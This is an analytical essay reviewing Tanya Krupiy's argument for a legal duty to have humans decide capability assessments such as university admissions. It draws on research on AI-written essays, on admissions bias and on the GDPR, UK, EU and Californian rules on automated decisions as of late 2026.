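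When human readers assessed applications in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants, or 2.6 points after adjustment for essay quality. In a separate experiment, officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written. They were often right, but the detector classified about a third of the essays they suspected as human work. An applicant with a naturally smooth style could therefore be marked down because an officer mistook their writing for AI's.

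In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in 81,663 applications to a selective American university between 2020 and 2024. Essays by richer and poorer applicants became more alike in vocabulary and complexity, and the change accelerated after 2023. This fits Krupiy's prediction of conformity only loosely, because the groups' averages had begun to converge before ChatGPT, and averages can converge while individual essays remain varied. If poorer applicants used to lose marks for their style, some convergence may have helped them.

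The admissions results suggest otherwise. Lee and colleagues estimated how closely each essay resembled AI-written text and compared applicants with the same grades and other credentials. Among better-off applicants, those they classed as high users had odds of admission about 11 per cent lower than non-users. Among applicants poor enough to have their fees waived, the odds were about 22 per cent lower. The study does not show that AI use caused the difference. Poorer applicants may have used the tools less effectively, or readers may have been more suspicious of polished prose from them.

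The style that applicants borrow from AI also resembles that of more privileged applicants. In a test reported in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a classifier trained on real applications labelled 74 to 90 per cent of AI-written essays as the work of applicants with college-educated parents, although only about half of the real applicants had such parents. Most of the AI-written essays also resembled those of private-school applicants. The test covered models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old, so newer ones may write differently.

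Pressure to conform therefore exists even without automated scoring. Automation could increase it, because applicants can practise against a fixed scoring rule far more easily than against a committee whose members disagree. Lira and colleagues gave a similar warning, and expected applicants from advantaged backgrounds to be better at tailoring their essays to an algorithm.

### The data double

The second half of Krupiy's case concerns how these methods affect a society's idea of a person. Krupiy borrows the term "data double" from the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson. They argue that a surveillance system separates a person from their surroundings, breaks them down into streams of data and reassembles the streams into a second, purely informational version of them. This version exists to help an organisation tell people apart, so it need not represent the person accurately.

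Krupiy compares turning a person into data to painting a bird, which becomes line and colour on the canvas. A poor painting does nothing to the real bird, but an applicant can lose a university place because of a poor data double. The comparison also applies to a paper transcript, which reduces years of work to a page. A predictive model goes further because it uses other people's records to predict how the applicant will perform.

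Krupiy also argues that what a model predicts is itself a social construct. Schools introduced tests partly to limit teachers' subjectivity, but a test still reflects someone's decision about which abilities count. For example, GRE scores poorly predicted how Yale lecturers rated their students. Similarly, a farmer has to know what conditions a plant needs, solve problems caused by bad weather and invent new methods when the environment changes, but an IQ test measures none of this directly.

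The definition of intellectual disability requires significant limits in both intellectual functioning and everyday adaptive behaviour. The usual threshold for limited intellectual functioning is an IQ two standard deviations below the average. Test designers typically set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so the threshold is 70 and roughly 2 per cent of people score below it. If everyone became better at the test, the designers could rescale it so that about 2 per cent still scored below 70.

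This supports the claim that the boundary is a convention, but Krupiy goes further and calls the distinction artificial. She says that everyone can participate fully in agrarian societies that do not prioritise literacy. That seems too strong, since a person who cannot plan ahead or learn from a failed harvest would struggle on a farm too. A construct can also measure something relevant. For example, a university that teaches through difficult texts has a good reason to ask whether applicants can understand them. Krupiy's argument, like the example of musical excellence, does establish that the university needs such a reason.

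### The optimal candidate

Krupiy then turns to ableism, the beliefs and practices that treat one kind of body or mind as the norm and rank others below it. A model identifies the combination of characteristics associated with the highest grades. The university then prefers applicants who have that combination, and over time people come to regard it as a sign of a superior person.

According to research Krupiy cites, partially sighted students face classmates and teachers who regard them as different, too little equipment such as recorders, and teachers who use assistive technology poorly. If their grades suffer, a model trained on grades places them further from the optimum, as it does the young mothers.

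Fineman's vulnerability theory treats variation in bodies and minds as an ordinary part of human life that needs no excuse. Krupiy gives the example of children who begin to speak late. People often reassure the parents of such children by mentioning that Albert Einstein did not talk until he was four, which implies that a late start has to be excused by exceptional ability.

The argument is persuasive about how a narrow target can make a lack of support look like a personal defect, but less persuasive about prediction in general. "Optimal" in a model means optimal for the chosen target, and a university could use the same methods to find out which students would gain most from extra equipment or teaching. It is people who conclude that a student with a high predicted grade is a superior person, and they drew that kind of conclusion long before machine learning existed.

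Krupiy draws a limited comparison between predictive models and eugenics, the movement that sought to improve the human population through selective breeding. Eugenicists measured physical and mental attributes, looked for correlations and claimed that poverty came from inherited traits. Predictive models also find correlations between characteristics and use them to group people, which Krupiy thinks can mark some groups as inferior. Krupiy states that data scientists do not aim to privilege one group over another.

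Even with that qualification, the resemblance is weak. Eugenicists claimed that heredity made people poor and used this to justify controlling who had children, whereas using an admissions model involves no claim about heredity. The resemblance lies in how people might interpret the model's results, and Krupiy expects them to do so badly because societies already stigmatise some groups. That fear is plausible, but Krupiy does not test it in the article.

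To the objection that admissions officers also rank people by grades, Krupiy replies that officers do so without claiming to describe what those candidates, or the groups they belong to, are capable of. But a model produces an account of which characteristics contributed to success or failure and which groups share them.

The study by Lira and colleagues contains one such account. In one analysis, Black students had about 23 per cent lower odds of graduating within six years than white students with similar test scores, activities and family backgrounds. It would be careless to read this gap as a difference in ability because, as Lira and colleagues point out, graduation also depends on things they did not measure, such as whether students can afford tuition, receive academic support and feel that they belong.

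Krupiy's reply therefore identifies a real difference, but the officer's approach is not always better. An officer may act on a view about a group without ever writing it down. A published figure can stigmatise people, but it can also show that a college is letting some of its students down, which is the kind of institutional failure Fineman wants the state to correct.

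## A legal duty to have humans decide

Krupiy concludes that the state should pass a law naming the contexts in which humans must make decisions. The main one is the evaluation of a person's capabilities, for example in education, employment and banking. Krupiy excludes the diagnosis of disease and the allocation of public services from the analysis and takes no position on automating them.

The article also contains a much broader rule, that organisations should avoid automated decisions that represent people in geometric space. Almost any statistical model does that. A lender's formula with two variables, income and debt, places each borrower at a point on a plane, so the broader rule would prohibit even a simple credit score. Krupiy recommends that legislators adopt the narrower rule, which is easier to defend.

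### The argument for the duty

The argument runs as follows:

1. A fair judgement of someone's capabilities has to consider the whole person, including the circumstances that have held them back.
2. Machines cannot do this in the current state of scientific knowledge.
3. Human oversight of the machine does not solve the problem.
4. A human therefore has to make the decision.

The demand for a view of the whole person rests partly on what people have told researchers. Krupiy cites Virginia Eubanks, who studied automated welfare systems in the United States and reported that people from disadvantaged backgrounds want decision-makers to recognise their humanity and understand their lives in context. Reuben Binns and colleagues interviewed people who worried that statistical methods reduce a person to a percentage. These findings would support a human decision even if a machine were equally accurate.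 But they fit universities better than banks, because a borrower may well prefer a lender who asks only about income and debts to one who wants to hear about family and illness.

The claim about what machines cannot do has weakened since 2020, because current language models can interpret an essay in its social context. An officer who reads the same file as a model also lacks whatever the file leaves out. A law based on machines' limits would need revision as they improved, unlike one based on people's wish for human recognition. The article doesn't separate these two grounds.

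Krupiy argues in two sentences that human oversight "may not be a practicable solution", because the machine is redundant once a person has read an application carefully. The implied alternative is an overseer who does not read carefully and so cannot notice what the machine missed.

One intermediate arrangement is to have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which protects groups much better than it protects any one applicant. Suppose a model scores 20,000 applications and officers read a random 1,000 in full. The officers could discover that the model consistently marks down applicants from one kind of school, and the university could then correct the model for everyone. But the officers would miss most of the individual mistakes, because 19,000 files would remain unread.

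There is good reason to doubt that human oversight works in practice. In a briefing on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), called many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems overly optimistic and warned that relying on them can harm individuals. Oversight can also blur responsibility, because the vendor can blame the officer who approved a decision and the officer can blame the software. One alternative is to require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. This would suit Fineman's theory at least as well as Krupiy's duty does, because it regulates the institution and not just the last step of its procedure.

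### Which decisions it would cover

The duty would cover only fully automated decisions, so it would not affect the way Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology use AI. The preamble to the EU's data protection regulation gives online recruitment and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples of decisions made without human intervention. The duty would therefore matter most in employment and banking. Krupiy extends the argument from universities to both fields but does not examine either in detail.

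A university that fully automated its decisions could comply by paying someone to approve the model's list. To prevent this, a statute would have to define a human decision. It might require that the officer read the application before seeing any score, have the authority to depart from the score, and record reasons. Krupiy proposes no such conditions, and says that more research is needed on which contexts require human decisions.

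### Whether people judge better

Careful reading costs money. If each of Virginia Tech's 57,622 applications got the twelve minutes the Brown evaluator had, reading them all once would take about 11,500 hours, or 24 people working full time for twelve weeks. At half an hour each, it would take 60 people. A wealthy university could afford 60 readers, but it could still keep to twelve minutes if the duty set no standard for the reading.

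How admissions officers use their discretion also matters. The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman, in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2023), linked college admissions records to test scores and parents' tax records. They found that children from the richest 1 per cent of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of twelve elite private colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. About two-thirds of the gap arose because the colleges admitted rich applicants at higher rates than others with equal scores.

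Preferences for the children of alumni and the recruitment of athletes explained most of that advantage in admission. Roughly 30 per cent came from officers' ratings of non-academic qualities, such as extracurricular activities and leadership. Applicants from private schools with affluent pupils tended to get higher ratings. These ratings did not predict success after college, whereas test scores and academic ratings did.

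This is awkward for Krupiy, because rating an applicant's personal qualities is the sort of judgement that the duty is meant to protect. A machine would not necessarily be fairer, since a model trained on these officers' ratings would learn to favour the same applicants. The preference for alumni's children is a college policy that an officer or a program could apply equally well. The study supports Krupiy's argument that the choice of criteria causes much of the harm, whether a person or a program applies them.

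In the British pilot, an algorithm reportedly chose the same applicants as admissions officers. If that result holds generally, a legal duty to have officers decide would not change who is admitted. The case for the duty would then depend on how people want to be treated and on whether they can hold someone to account.

Krupiy responds to the point about human prejudice by arguing that universities can take measures to reduce explicit and implicit bias. The article gives no figures for how well these measures work, and universities can also take measures to reduce bias in a model. Krupiy argues more convincingly that someone who reads an application can notice that the procedure itself disadvantages the candidate, and can report it. For example, an officer may see that the form has no place to mention caring for a sick parent. A language model could also flag such cases, but only if the university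 had thought to ask for it. Still, reporting a problem achieves little if the problem is a policy the university wants to keep.

### Who gets the blame

Krupiy's argument about accountability is that rejected applicants will blame themselves and not the process or the state. This argument does not depend on whether humans or AI systems judge more accurately. Krupiy adds that people can more easily describe an injustice from their own experience than explain how a model interacted with their circumstances.

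The article offers no direct evidence that people react in this way, and England's grading model of 2020 is a counterexample. Pupils blamed the model and the government, not themselves. But they all received their results on the same day, the regulator published how many grades the model had lowered, and they could compare their grades with their teachers' estimates. Krupiy's prediction is more plausible for a person turned down for a loan or a job, who usually has nothing to compare the decision with and does not know who else the same model rejected.

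Human decisions can be just as obscure as AI decisions. A committee's rejection letter rarely explains much, and Chetty and colleagues needed tax records to measure how far elite colleges favoured the rich. The accountability argument therefore mainly supports making organisations publish their criteria and explain refusals. A human decision-maker would help if the law also made that person accountable for the decision.

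### The law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes fairly close to Krupiy's proposal. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this as a prohibition in principle, so a person does not have to object first. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In those cases a human may become involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks.

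The GDPR is broader than Krupiy's definition in one respect. In 2023 the Court considered a case in which a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had led a lender to refuse a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a university might not avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign whatever list a model produced.

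The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review under data protection law helped determine whether a decision counted as solely automated and was also a compliance task. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since reversed the default. Since February 2026, when its rules on automated decisions took effect, organisations have been allowed to automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request.

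The UK retained a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. An admissions model that used illness or ethnicity to adjust for disadvantage would therefore face tighter limits than one that ranked applicants by grades alone, although Krupiy objects more strongly to the grades-only model.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems used for educational admissions, recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. These uses correspond to Krupiy's three examples. The Act permits such systems, but providers must manage risks, check their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must appoint competent overseers who can override it. People adversely affected by a significant decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Most of these duties were originally due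 to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as admissions.

California does require humans to make some health insurance decisions. Under a 2024 statute that took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may determine that treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and the insurer's software may not rely solely on group data. These last two requirements closely resemble Krupiy's objection to judging an applicant by the results of similar people.

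| Law | Fully automated refusals | What a human must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bans them, with three exceptions | Take part in the decision, or review it on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Permits most of them, with a stricter rule for sensitive data | Review the decision on request |
| EU AI Act | Permits them, subject to other laws | Oversee the system |
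| California's 2024 law on health insurers | Bans them where medical necessity is at issue | Make the decision |

The Californian law shows that a legislature can enact such a duty, but the task was easier there than it would be for university admissions. Physicians have licences and professional standards, which admissions officers mostly lack. The law also targets decisions to refuse, delay or change care, so it need not slow approvals. A selective university cannot separate approvals from refusals in this way, because offering a place to one applicant means denying it to another.

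According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Australia's human rights commission noted the GDPR's prohibition but recommended a milder measure, under which government agencies would assess the effects on human rights before adopting an AI-informed system. A legal article, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that the two laws do not adequately address the quality of oversight, and calls for continuous checks on whether human control is effective. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses whether a right to a human decision is becoming a human right, a claim that remains controversial.

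### From a duty to a ban on predictions

Krupiy's other work relies heavily on human rights law. *The ascendance of artificial intelligence*, published in March 2020, some months before the article, argued that existing bans on discrimination give protected groups a right to define their own identity, and that representing their members in a mathematical model can violate this right. Its main example is Roma children, some of whom scored poorly on school admission tests because they did not speak the language or because the tests reflected the majority's culture. The authorities then placed them in special schools. A model that grouped the children by their scores would represent them as having little aptitude.

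If this argument succeeded, courts could act without a new statute. But it makes a large inference from the treaty bodies' respect for how people identify themselves to a right to control every statistical representation of them. Also, in the Roma example, human officials caused the harm with an ordinary test.

In *Disability discrimination in the digital realm* (2023), Krupiy and Martin Scheinin, an international human rights lawyer, argued that the use of AI can itself construct a disability. They proposed a test for digital discrimination based on disability, which they would read into the UN disability convention. They then developed a general test that applies beyond a fixed list of protected characteristics. This partly addresses Krupiy's complaint in the 2020 article about lists of protected groups.

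In 2024 Krupiy turned to particular statutes. *The need to update the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Krupiy, 2024) called for changes to make the EU's law comply with human rights. Newcastle University's *Browsing publications by Dr Tanya Krupiy* lists two pieces from the same year on updating the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination law, on the ground that AI widens gaps in its protection. In *The UK's approach to governing AI risks exacerbating inequalities*, Krupiy (2025) warned that the Labour government could fail in its mission to create a more equal society unless it changed its approach to AI. Krupiy and McLeod Rogers (2025), in a chapter of *Mapping Artificial Intelligence and Human Intersections*, ask human rights lawyers to rethink the concept of harm, because a technology's effects spread from individuals to communities and whole societies.

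These writings supplement the 2020 proposal. A duty to have humans decide would apply before harm occurs and could operate alongside discrimination law, which usually provides a remedy after someone has suffered harm and can prove it.

Krupiy went further than in 2020 in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee on the use of AI by public authorities. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Tetyana Krupiy* states that people cannot adequately oversee AI and urges the government to ban its use to make predictions about people. A ban would close the largest gap in the original proposal, because an officer could no longer rely on a predicted score. It could also stop a university from predicting which students will need extra teaching or equipment, even though such predictions would help some of the people Krupiy wants to protect.

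Krupiy also submitted evidence to a wider inquiry by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (Krupiy, *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry*, 2025). The committee received more than 70 written submissions. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, whose warning that AI could displace human compassion Krupiy had cited in 2020. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

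The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published the same day, sets out the main recommendations. The committee wants Parliament to prohibit some uses of AI outright, possibly including inappropriate profiling, and to require prior approval for others that pose a high risk. It also wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, because the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee shares Krupiy's distrust of nominal oversight, but these recommendations do not include a general duty to have humans judge capabilities. The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared when campaigners complained to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December.
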